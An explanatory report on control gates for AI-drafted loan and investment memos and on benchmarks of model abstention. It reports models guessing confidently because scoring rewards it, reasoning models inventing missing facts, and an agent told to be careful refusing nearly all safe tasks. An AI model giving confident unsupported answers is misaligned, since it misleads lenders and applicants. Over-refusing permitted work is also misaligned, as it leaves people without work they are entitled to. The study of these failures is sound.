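Delay is probably the cost that lenders are most likely to get wrong, because their accounts don't record the profit lost when a sound business waits three weeks and goes to a competitor.

These costs are all the lender's, but a good business that can't get a loan may lose far more than the $8 per $100 that the lender would have earned. If the lender also counted a loss of $12 per $100 to each good business it refused, it would approve loans without review up to a default probability of 25% instead of 11.8%. It would lose money on the riskiest of these loans, so few lenders would do this. But counting the applicant's loss as zero is also a choice, and whoever is responsible for credit policy should know they have made it.

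## Gate designs and the tests of their logic

A gate that only sets a threshold on the default probability wouldn't reliably stop the loan memo that claims steady growth although a year's tax return is missing, or the equity memo based on an outdated report. A model can be very confident in both. A firm therefore needs several gates that check different things, and someone accountable for each.

### Eight gates in sequence

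The table shows one possible sequence of gates. A gate's owner is accountable for its rule and for what happens to the cases it stops. "Refuse" means that the firm doesn't run the tool or release the money, not that it turns down the applicant.

| Gate | Test | Owner | Result of failure | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Has the firm approved the tool for this kind of memo? | Manager of the tool | Refuse to run it | The request and the version of the approved-use list |
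| Complete inputs | Does the file hold every document the conclusion needs? | Loan operations or research staff | Hold for evidence | The missing document, who must get it and by when |
| Similarity to validated cases | Is the case within the range the validator tested? | Validator | Refer to an analyst | The feature that is out of range |
| Source support | Does a passage in the file support each claim? | Reviewer | Hold for evidence, or refer | Each claim with its passage, or the reason there is none |
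| Recalculation | Does ordinary code get the same figures from the sources? | Developer | Refer, with both figures | The inputs, the formula and both results |
| Confidence threshold | Is the estimated risk of error below the limit? | Executive responsible for credit or investment policy | Refer | The score, the limit and the model version |
| Conflict between sources | Do the sources agree, and is there a newer one? | Reviewer | Hold for the newer source, or refer | Both sources, their dates and who chose between them |
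| Authority at commitment | Are the approval, the limits and the evidence still valid? | Approver | Refuse release and return the case to the approver | The approval, the time of the check and what had changed |

The loan memo passes the first gate if the lender has approved the tool for drafting small-business memos. It fails the second because a return is missing, and the case waits while a named employee asks for the return.

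Suppose the lender had no completeness gate and revenue was $700,000 in the first year and $900,000 in the third. The similarity gate might pass the memo, since the business is of an ordinary size and age. The source gate can match both figures to the returns, but it finds no support for "steadily", which is a claim about the middle year. The recalculation gate confirms that revenue grew by 29% overall, but a collapse followed by a recovery could produce the same growth. The source gate therefore stops the memo only if it checks the word "steadily" as well as the numbers.

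When the missing return arrives, it shows revenue of $450,000. The word "steadily" was unsupported before and is now false, so the reviewer can delete it, though the business may still deserve the loan.

The equity memo gets much further through the gates. The firm has approved the tool for this use, the annual report is in the file, the company resembles those the validator tested, every figure matches the report, the ratios are correct and the model's confidence is high. The next gate finds no conflict if it compares only the documents in the file, because there is only one. It has to search the public register of filings to find the newer report. The firm then holds the memo back and has the system redraft it with the higher debt figure from that report.

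A document in the file may not reach the model. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a format for linking AI output to its evidence and report their company's internal tests of its own system. In 118 of 221 selected cases, the software that prepared the model's input cut out the text containing the answer. After a repair, the text stayed in all 221. A completeness gate should therefore check what the model received as well as what is in the file.

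The confidence gate is the easiest to adjust, which is a reason to record its settings. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trains a model to choose between "yes", "no" and "TBD", using examples where the evidence was insufficient. The thresholds stay outside the model as a written policy, so a firm can tighten them without retraining and later see which ones applied.

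### Accept, reject or abstain

A gate that can only pass or fail a claim treats an unsupported claim the same as a false one. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three results for checking the numerical answers of financial AI agents. The system accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes, rejects it if a check proves an error, and abstains if a required check can't reach a result or no check applies.

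A language model first extracts each figure in the answer, along with its period, its unit and a quotation from the source. Ordinary code then discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the source or doesn't contain the number, so the model can't support a figure with an invented passage. More code checks whether the cited documents were public by the relevant date, whether the sources contain the figures, whether the figures are comparable, whether the arithmetic is right and whether the formula suits the question.

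Guan and colleagues based these checks on 190 wrong answers from an existing dataset. In 145 of them (76%), the main fault was missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two were mainly arithmetic or accounting errors. Recalculation alone would therefore catch very few of the wrong answers. The shares are rough because a single call to a language model classified each error and nobody checked the labels, but the gap between 145 and two is large.

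Recalculation also works only if the code's formula doesn't come from the model. In one example, a model gave Texas Instruments' total current assets as $8,946 million, which was the correct sum of the four items it had added. The company's filing includes a fifth item in the total, inventory of $4,804 million, so the correct figure was $13,750 million. Code that repeated the model's addition would have confirmed the wrong answer.

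#### Why a failed heuristic check leads to abstention

Some checks are heuristic, meaning that they usually work but prove nothing. For example, a model can be trained to judge whether a passage supports a sentence. If it finds no support, the sentence may be false, the passage may be badly worded, or the model may be wrong. FinVerify then abstains. It rejects an answer only if an authoritative check fails, such as when the answer contradicts a figure that the company filed.

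The rule makes sense because "this claim is false" is also a conclusion and needs its own evidence. If a tool can't find the $900,000 in a poorly scanned tax return, the lender still doesn't know whether the revenue figure is correct. Rejecting the figure could lead an officer to refuse the loan for a reason that isn't true.

Ozturk and Aydiner tested two automatic heuristic scores for separating passages that contradict a claim from passages that don't address it. Each score put fewer than 1% of the pairs in the intended order, probably because a contradicting passage shares more words with the claim than an irrelevant one does, so it looks like better support.

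#### FinVerify's test results

Guan and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The table compares the system with accepting every answer that contains a figure. "Stopped" includes both rejections and abstentions.

| Benchmark | What FinVerify could check against | Wrong answers stopped | Correct answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | Figures and totals that companies filed in machine-readable form | 95 of 96 | 17 of 501 |
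| Agent Finance Reasoning | The agent's working and tables from annual reports | 169 of 190 | 98 of 167 |
| FinanceBench-67 | Passages from filings and the filings themselves | 18 of 22 | 16 of 45 |
| FinQA | A passage and a table | 44 of 93 | 86 of 483 |
| TAT-QA | A passage and a table | 11 of 54 | 40 of 541 |

The results depended heavily on the evidence available to the system. When it had filed figures to compare, it stopped nearly every wrong answer and few correct ones. When it had only a passage and a table, it stopped more correct answers than wrong ones. An investment firm studying a public company is in something like the first situation because it has the company's filings. A small business has no public accounts to compare, so its lender is closer to the second.

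When FinVerify checked the agents' multi-step answers, 76.7% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 46.8% with no check and 56.4% with a language model as judge. FinVerify is supposed to reject an answer only when it can prove an error, but 65 of the 200 multi-step answers it rejected were correct. The code can only prove an error in the inputs it receives, and a language model prepares those inputs. For this benchmark, the system also counted a missing part of an answer as a violation.

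The comparison with the judge somewhat favors FinVerify because the judge didn't see all the filings that FinVerify used. The checks also came from the same 190 wrong answers that appear in the multi-step benchmark. Guan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present the system as an aid to human reviewers, not a replacement.

FinVerify would probably accept the equity memo. Its date check looks for documents published too late for the analyst to have used. An old report passes that check, and the memo's figures match it.

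### Mandatory gates and compensating scores

A firm could combine its gates by adding up risk points and stopping a memo only when the total reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.6, and an outdated source adds 0.45 points, an unsupported claim 0.30 and a missing document 0.25. The loan memo has an unsupported claim and a missing document, so it scores 0.55 and passes. The equity memo has an outdated source, so it scores 0.45 and also passes.

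*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) takes its weights and limit from a software vendor's published example, which uses a weighted score to decide which suspicious messages to quarantine. A message with an 85% probability of being a request for login details scores only 0.38 if nothing else is wrong, so it gets through. Zabolotnii proposes mandatory gates instead. If the AI agent fails one gate, it can't act, however well it does on the others.

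Whether a strong result on one gate can offset a weak result on another depends on what the gates measure. When a lender weighs advantages, strong collateral can reasonably make up for modest earnings. But if a gate checks whether evidence exists, a good result elsewhere doesn't supply it. Strong collateral, for example, doesn't show revenue for the missing year. High confidence doesn't supply the evidence either, so Zabolotnii allows low confidence to reduce what an agent may do but doesn't allow high confidence to waive a check.

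In his main test, a coding agent attempted file changes, some of which broke the rules. With the vendor's weights and limit, the points system allowed 56 of the 63 changes that it should have blocked, and all 24 that needed human review. The mandatory gates allowed none, but only after he had improved their detectors using the same cases. Before that, they missed seven of the 24 that needed review.

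He also found that a points system with a low enough limit makes the same decisions as the mandatory gates. For yes-or-no signals, the limit must be no higher than the smallest weight, which is 0.25 here, so that any single failure stops the memo. The choice between points and gates therefore matters less than whether one serious failure is enough to stop a memo.

Neither method can act on a fault that no gate checks for. When an AI model from another company wrote 79 new rule-breaking changes without seeing the gates, both methods allowed 35 of them. Seventeen of the 35 were faults that the detectors weren't designed to catch, and two got through only because the test was set up wrongly. The other 16 were real misses, out of 62 changes that the detectors should have caught. For the equity memo, making the other gates mandatory wouldn't help a firm catch a newer filing if it has no gate for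 one.

Mandatory gates can also be too strict. If a missing return couldn't change the decision, stopping the memo is a false abstention. Narrowing the gate is better than letting other results outweigh it. The lender could require three returns for any claim about a trend but only the latest one for a small loan with full collateral. Zabolotnii lets a firm leave out a gate that doesn't apply, as long as the policy records the gate's scope and the reason.

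A gate may also fail to run, for example when the register of filings is offline. Zabolotnii treats an unknown result like a failure. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT*, describes a retail-pricing system that only reports such a check as not evaluated and can still act if the others pass. That might be acceptable when pricing a snack, but an unknown result should stop a large loan or purchase from going ahead.

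### Three triggers for abstention

A memo that stops with the message "insufficient confidence" gives the analyst nothing to do. In *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), each abstention names the condition that failed and leads to a specific next step. There are three triggers:

- **Missing specification.** The agent lacks information that the action requires. If a manager asks it to give Sarah a bonus and there are two Sarahs, it should ask which one.
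- **Unverified state.** The agent can't confirm something that the action depends on, such as whether a server has restarted. It should make one limited check and hand the case to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
- **Missing authority.** The action would commit the organisation, and nobody has approved that particular action. The agent should prepare it, state what it would do and wait for approval.

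The loan memo has the first problem, and the right response is to ask specifically for the middle year's return. The equity memo has the second problem, because the system hasn't confirmed that the memo's annual report is the latest. One search of the register would show whether it is. The third problem arises when an agent is ready to send the money or place the order.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian derive the triggers from what the action requires, not from low confidence, so even an agent with a very high confidence score has to stop if the employee's name is ambiguous. A separate confidence threshold covers cases where those requirements are met but the answer is uncertain.

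The gate's checks are in code that runs before the agent can use a tool, because someone can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. In 144 simulated cases with seven models, the agents stopped in 87.5% to 91% of the 120 hazardous cases and completed between 18 and 22 of the 24 safe ones. With only written instructions to be careful, one model completed one safe case, compared with 19 without those instructions. The cases concerned personnel work and computer systems, and none involved lending or investment. The estimates of false abstention are rough because there were only 24 safe cases.

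Several triggers can apply at once. Cadahia Delgado's pricing system divides its reasons for waiting into invalid assumptions, recent market changes and too little useful data, because each needs a different remedy. In one test, 71 of the 89 cases it stopped had both invalid assumptions and too little data, so more data alone wouldn't have been enough. A lender should therefore check whether its tool is suitable for a business before asking the owner for another document, because she may otherwise spend a week finding a tax return for a system that can't assess her business.

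### Authority at the moment of commitment

A credit officer might approve a loan on Monday, and the payments clerk might send the money on Friday. In between, the officer may lose her authority, another loan may use up the lending limit, or the borrower may file for bankruptcy. Even though the approval was valid on Monday, the clerk should check again before sending the money.

In *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (November 2026), Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt test this problem for payments. They built 144 histories by applying 18 changes, such as a withdrawal of authority just before commitment, to each of eight situations, some of them insurance claims. They compared several ways of deciding whether to release a payment with a separately coded reference check, which allowed 21 histories and blocked 123. A system that reused the information from the earlier assessment released 23 of the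 123 and blocked one of the 21 it should have allowed. Two systems that rechecked everything at commitment matched the reference in all 144.

The test shows that a correct assessment and a correct approval don't prevent a wrong release if the facts change afterwards. The 23 releases don't mean that banks using old information would wrongly release 19% of blocked payments, because Kurz and colleagues chose histories with many changes at awkward moments, and real payments would have far fewer.

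The recheck also has to cover limits that several transactions share. One payment of 40 fits under a limit of 70, but two exceed it. If the system checks both before it records either, both go through. Kurz and colleagues therefore have the system check the limit and reserve the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt. An investment firm needs the same arrangement if two agents can buy shares in the same company.

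Evidence can change after an approval, so a gate needs to recheck it as well as authority. In Zabolotnii's design, an approval applies only to the versions of the evidence, the rules and the output that the reviewer saw, and it lapses if any of them changes before the action. He wrote 18 short scenarios by hand, and a system that kept old approvals after such changes got five of them wrong. The investment committee's approval of the purchase would lapse if the company filed its newer report afterwards, provided the firm was still checking the register.

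Requiring a new approval for every small correction, such as a spelling fix, could become tiresome, so a firm should probably define in advance which changes send the memo back to the committee.

### Decision records

A held case needs an owner, just as an approved one does. Kurz and colleagues give each hold a responsible person and a substitute, a permitted next step, deadlines for reviewing the case and updating the customer, and an escalation route. If a deadline passes, the case moves to someone more senior, but the delay never counts as permission to release the money.

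Suppose the business applied on 1 March and the completeness gate stopped its memo on 3 March. A useful record would contain:

- the gate, the version of its rule and the missing document;
- the version of the draft and the documents that the model received;
- the checks that didn't run, and why;
- the employee responsible, her substitute and what she may do next;
- the legal deadline of 31 March for acting on the application or sending a notice;
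- who ended the hold, when, and on what evidence.

If the confidence gate never ran, the record should leave the confidence score empty and give the reason. Ozturk and Aydiner warn against entering zero or a default value, because someone may later read it as a measurement. An average score, for example, would make it look as if the system had assessed the borrower.

A reviewer also can't tell from a list of transactions whether the system followed the right rule. In an example from Kurz and colleagues, a payment needs more evidence, and the system can either make a quick internal check or ask for clarification, which takes longer but involves less work for the bank. In one version, the bank's policy prioritises saving its own effort, so the system is right to ask for clarification. In another, the policy puts the customer first, but the bank mistakenly reverses the priority when setting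 up the system, so the system asks for clarification for the wrong reason. The amount, time and result are the same in both versions. A reviewer can tell them apart only if the bank has kept both the rule it authorised and the rule the system used.

Even a complete record proves only what happened. A firm can store every document, version and signature for the equity memo and protect them from alteration, but the debt figure will still be out of date. Some abstentions also leave no record. If an agent decides on its own not to call a tool, it never reaches the checks that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian placed in front of the tool, so their software logs nothing.

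### How false abstentions add up

If eight gates work independently and each wrongly stops 3% of sound cases, together they wrongly stop about 22%, because the chance that a sound case passes all eight is 0.97⁸, or 78.4%. Out of 950 sound memos, they would stop roughly 205. Reviewing those at twelve minutes each would take an analyst 41 hours.

Eight gates that each wrongly stop 3% of sound cases would together stop 3% if they all stopped the same cases, and 24% if they never stopped the same one. To keep the total at 5% with independent gates, each could wrongly stop only about 0.64%. To show with 95% confidence that one gate meets that standard, a validator would need to test it on about 470 sound cases with no false stops. Few small lenders could do this for eight gates, so they have a good reason to use fewer.

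Cadahia Delgado's study shows that testing only part of a gate can miss many of its errors. His system recommends price changes to a manufacturer that sells through shops, and it waits when the data can't support a recommendation. He tested it on 400 simulated cases in which the data could support a recommendation, so every stop was a mistake. An entry check and the first four guards stopped 58 cases (14.5%), within the 20% limit he had set beforehand. The full decision function, which has three more guards, stopped 209 (52.2%).

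Two guards accounted for the whole increase. One wrongly stopped 33% of the sound cases and the other 20%. If these two and the earlier checks had acted independently, together they would have stopped about 54% of them, close to the measured rate. A designer who knew the separate rates could have predicted the problem by simple arithmetic.

The worse of the two guards checks whether the costs used to estimate demand also move with competitors' prices. Costs and competitors' prices both rise with general inflation, so inflation alone often triggered the guard. Run by itself, it stopped 26.5% of sound cases. After Cadahia Delgado removed inflation from the data, it stopped 1.5%, while the share of real problems it caught fell only from 43.8% to 42.5%. He had not yet tested the repair in the full system. A lender whose gate stops too many cases should look for a similar fault before loosening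 the threshold.

False abstentions cost money too, so whether the gates were worthwhile depended on how expensive wrong price changes were. In the original simulation, where raising the price was nearly always right, the system gave up profit equal to 15.0% of what the manufacturer earned at its current prices, compared with 5.2% for always following the recommendation. However, it reduced harmful price changes from 9.9% to 0.2% of cases. In a variant where wrong changes cost more, the system gave up 8.7%, compared with 12.7% for always following the recommendation.

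He then wrote a different simulated market, where the system acted on only 12.6% of the sound cases and on 14.9% of the unsound ones, where it should have stopped. It caused harm in 3.6% of cases, compared with 35.7% for always acting. But a rule that acted equally often at random would have caused harm in 5.0%, so most of the reduction came from acting rarely.

A lender can use the same comparison. If its gates stop 30% of memos and bad loans fall by 30%, the gates work no better than stopping memos at random. The lender should also count, for each gate, the bad memos and the sound memos that no other gate would have stopped. If all of these memos are sound, the lender should remove the gate.

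### What constructed cases can show

Constructed cases are good for testing whether a gate does what its designer intended, because the right answer is known and a researcher can repeat events that are rare in real loans, such as the withdrawal of an approval one second before commitment. The tests also exposed faults that a review of the design could easily have missed, including the gaps in Zabolotnii's detectors and the guard that reacted to inflation.

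But these tests can't show whether the gates help a working lender. They don't include applicants who go to a competitor after a long wait, or analysts who click through holds to clear a backlog. The researchers also chose which faults to put in the test cases and in what proportions. Kurz and colleagues wrote both their system and the reference check it agrees with, so the agreement shows that they coded their rules correctly but doesn't show that the rules suit a bank.

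The papers also differ in who wrote them and how much outside review they received. Two independent researchers and two people at New York University and Columbia University wrote *FinVerify* for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference. Kurz and colleagues published in the journal of Kurz's own institute. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian work at Brown University and call their results preliminary. Zabolotnii, Cadahia Delgado and Chandrasekaran each wrote alone, and their preprints list no journal or conference that reviewed them. Chandrasekaran works for a company in the field, and Ozturk and Aydiner are affiliated with the developer of the system they tested. Zabolotnii directed AI coding assistants to write the original software for his tests.

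None of this makes the arithmetic wrong, and several of these papers report results that count against their own designs. But a lender shouldn't copy a threshold or an error rate from any of them. It could run the gates on its own recent files without letting them stop any memos, then have an experienced analyst check samples of both the memos the gates would have stopped and those they would have passed. That would give it error rates for its own borrowers and documents, but it wouldn't show how staff and applicants behave once the gates can delay a loan.

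## Benchmarks of whether language models withhold unsupported answers

A lender would need fewer gates if the language model that drafts its memos declined to describe a trend when a tax return was missing. Researchers measure whether models abstain in such cases with benchmarks that include questions a model shouldn't answer. The results depend heavily on the kind of question, and benchmark scoring usually awards no points for abstaining.

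### How to test abstention

The simplest way to test whether a model withholds unsupported answers is to take an answerable question and delete the information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this with three existing maths and science benchmarks. It adds 17 other datasets, for a total of more than 35,000 questions, and sorts the reasons for abstaining into six kinds. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

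| Reason to abstain | Example from lending or investment |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What will these shares be worth in five years? |
| The question has a false premise | Why did revenue fall in the third year? (It rose.) |
| The model's training data may be out of date | Who runs the company now? |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | Is the owner a good manager? |
| The context lacks a key detail | Did revenue grow steadily? (One of three tax returns is missing.) |
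| The intent is unclear | What is the company's margin? (It could be gross, operating or net.) |

The loan memo belongs in the fifth row. The equity memo is close to the third row, except that the document is out of date rather than the model's training data.

A benchmark also needs answerable questions, because otherwise a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. Suppose a lender asks two models the same 100 questions about loan files, and the files contain the answers to only 75 of them.

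| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answer, although the file contained the right one | 13 | 5 |
| Unsupported answer, where the file contained none | 23 | 4 |
| Sound abstention | 2 | 21 |
| False abstention | 2 | 10 |

Both models have an accuracy of 60%, but A gives 36 bad answers and B gives 9. If a bad answer costs the lender $400 on average and an abstention costs $20 of an analyst's time, A's bad answers and abstentions cost $14,480 and B's cost $4,220. Since both models give the same number of correct answers, B is cheaper whenever a bad answer costs more than an abstention.

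Researchers often report abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It is 8% for A and 84% for B. Precision is the share of abstentions that are justified. B's is only 68%, because the file contained the answers to ten of the 31 questions B passed to an analyst. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested generally had high precision.

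### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is a better strategy than abstaining, however small p is.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmark scoring that favors guessing over abstaining is a major reason models still state falsehoods confidently, since developers use benchmark scores to choose among training methods and models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while an answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

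Kalai and colleagues also explain where the errors come from. A model first learns to predict text, and some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the training data contain no errors. A small company's revenue is this kind of fact, and may never have appeared in the training data. A model answering from memory would have little basis for an answer, so the lender needs to supply the tax returns.

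OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter article about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

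These figures don't show how many of the abstentions were false. A separate run in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, allows a rough estimate. GPT-5-mini first answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and abstained on 63.2%. When the researchers told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it abstained on 1.5%, but its correct answers rose only to 21.8%. About 9% of the additional answers were right, so most of the abstentions had been sensible. Its accuracy was now higher than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions.

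### Scoring with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much a wrong answer costs. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A guess then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when:

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% certainty, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. This is Chow's rule with the penalty written into the prompt. In the lender example above, an abstention costs $20 and an error costs $400, so the lender would want an answer only when the chance of error is below 5%, which corresponds to a penalty of 19.

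A test in February 2026 put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with varying penalties for wrong answers. The models nearly always abstained more when the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% certainty. A lender therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" to produce answers that are right 90% of the time.

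The researchers also tested a gate in which the model answers twice, the same model judges whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The next table shows the results for questions that didn't mention scoring. The percentages are differences between published scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Right, wrong and withheld without the gate | Right, wrong and withheld with the gate |
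|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

For GPT-5, the gate removed about 30 wrong answers and about seven right ones per 100 questions. Most lenders would accept that exchange, but it lowers the model's accuracy score, as it does for the other three models. When the prompt included the penalty, the gate improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

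This gate detects guesses that change from one attempt to the next. It would not catch the outdated debt figure in the equity memo, because two drafts based on the same outdated report would give the same figure.

#### Objections

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty, so a test that includes one differs from ordinary use. This difference matters less to a lender, which can include a penalty in the instructions it writes for its own tool.

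The causal claim is harder to establish. The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adding the gate, but it doesn't measure how much of the models' overconfidence comes from developers pursuing such scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so at least one company doesn't let accuracy on every benchmark decide which models it releases. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

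Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they think a few specialised tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), however, cites their argument as a reason to build a specialised test. The test measures restraint, resistance to hallucination and calibration together. It uses questions about invented subjects, obscure facts and events after the model's training, as well as questions whose context the testers withheld. The specialised test is more useful to a lender, who isn't trying to change how the industry ranks models. The questions with withheld context are the closest to a loan file with a missing tax return.

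#### Reading a hallucination rate

Benchmarks that report wrong answers separately can still mislead people who don't check what each percentage is a share of. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. These add up to more than 100% because the hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. If the website copied the figures accurately, the model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of the remaining 43%).

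The website divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gave about 1.5 wrong answers for every correct one, but the same figures imply about 0.65. To avoid this mistake, a lender comparing vendors should ask for the number of right, wrong and withheld answers out of all questions.

### AbstentionBench's results

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking of models is out of date. Their findings about what helps or harms abstention may remain useful for longer.

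Larger models weren't noticeably better at recognising unanswerable questions. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had almost the same average recall. The kind of question mattered much more. Models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in one set about things nobody knows, but almost none in MediQ, a medical set.

Models often performed poorly on questions with missing context, the category that matters most for loan files. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Training the models to follow instructions improved abstention on most kinds of question but made it worse when context was missing. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained too few examples with missing context.

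#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them mainly on problems with a definite right answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in maths and science. When a question left out necessary information, they often invented it and gave a definite answer.

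Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test. These models are old now, but the finding suggests that if a vendor replaces the model in a drafting tool with a reasoning version, the tool may get better at calculating ratios but worse at flagging a missing tax return. A lender that retested only accuracy could approve the change without detecting that decline.

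The intermediate steps often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. A gate could therefore look for doubts in the working as well as in the answer, but it would withhold many good answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the working as abstentions, precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own steps.

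A simpler remedy, a general instruction describing when a model shouldn't answer, worked better. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. The researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but a lender could try it with almost no effort.

#### Errors in grading

With this many questions, researchers need software to classify responses as abstentions or answers. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model, whose labels matched human labels in 88% of a sample. If it mislabeled abstentions and answers at the same 12% rate, a true gap of 20 percentage points between two models would be measured as about 15. Small differences in a ranking may therefore not reflect real differences between models.

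Graders can also be biased in one direction. The language model that Guan and colleagues used as a judge tended to reject correct answers. On questions about figures in company filings, it was right in only 58.0% of cases. A lender that uses a language model to grade its tests should have an analyst regrade a sample.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A firm could also have the model output a confidence level with each answer and withhold answers whose confidence is below a set threshold. These confidence levels are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

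*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult maths problems. GPT-5 and o4-mini were right more often when they stated higher confidence. For the other leading models tested, accuracy hardly changed with stated confidence, so a confidence cutoff would have withheld correct and incorrect answers alike. The researchers then trained a model with rewards for stating confidence that matched its results, and its stated confidence came to predict accuracy well. Poor calibration therefore seems correctable through training, but a lender still has to test the model it uses.

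Calibration is the wrong measure for judging a gate. A gate needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

#### Confidence from a separate check

Abdaljalil and colleagues scored answers with a separate program instead of asking the models for their confidence. The program compared each part of a scientific claim with the evidence and based the score on how strongly the evidence supported or contradicted it. The researchers report that withholding low-scoring answers often halved the error rate.

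That is true only when the system withholds many answers. On SciFact, a set of claims to check against research papers, withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of answers reduced the error rate from about 60% to about 50%. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, withholding the same share raised the error rate slightly for all six models. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. The scores evidently ranked some wrong answers above right ones, so a lender can't assume that a small amount of abstention will help.

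The SciFact result has another problem. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system defaulted to a noncommittal answer every time and scored 100%. This suggests that nearly every claim in the test had the same correct label. If so, the test couldn't measure whether the system recognised sufficient evidence. Before trusting any abstention score, a lender should check what a system that always abstained would have scored.

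### Tests on financial documents

FinanceBench (2023) is a natural starting point for a lender or investment firm because it asks questions about companies' filings. Like the older sets FinQA and TAT-QA and newer tests of financial agents, it mainly compares final answers with a reference answer, as Guan and colleagues note. A high score shows that a model can find or calculate a figure, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would withhold an answer if the figure were missing.

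An agent can also use the wrong number even when it looks correct. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. Another took Walmart's figures from the wrong table and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. They also cite NumTrace, a benchmark that scores each number separately from the company, period and unit it belongs to. Most of the claims that failed had the right number but got at least one of these details wrong, so a test that compares only numbers would pass them.

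The answer key may be uncertain too. Guan and colleagues' system accepted 33 of 67 answers on a FinanceBench subset, and four of those were graded wrong. All four contained values that appear in the benchmark's reference answers or follow from them, so it is doubtful that all four were errors. With so few questions, regrading these four could raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 88% to as much as 100%.

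Benchmarks also score answers to individual questions, while a credit officer approves a whole memo. If each memo contains 40 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of memos will contain at least one error. Guan and colleagues mention research that found this pattern in AI-written investment memos, where few claims were wrong but many memos contained an error.

### Testing a lender's own documents

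Benchmarks are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for finding weaknesses, such as the effect of missing context, that a lender should look for in its own tool. A good score doesn't validate the tool, because validation applies to a stated use. The lender's use involves scanned tax returns, its own instructions and the software that feeds documents to the model, any of which could change the result. A model that abstains correctly on a two-sentence maths problem may not notice one missing return in an 80-page loan file.

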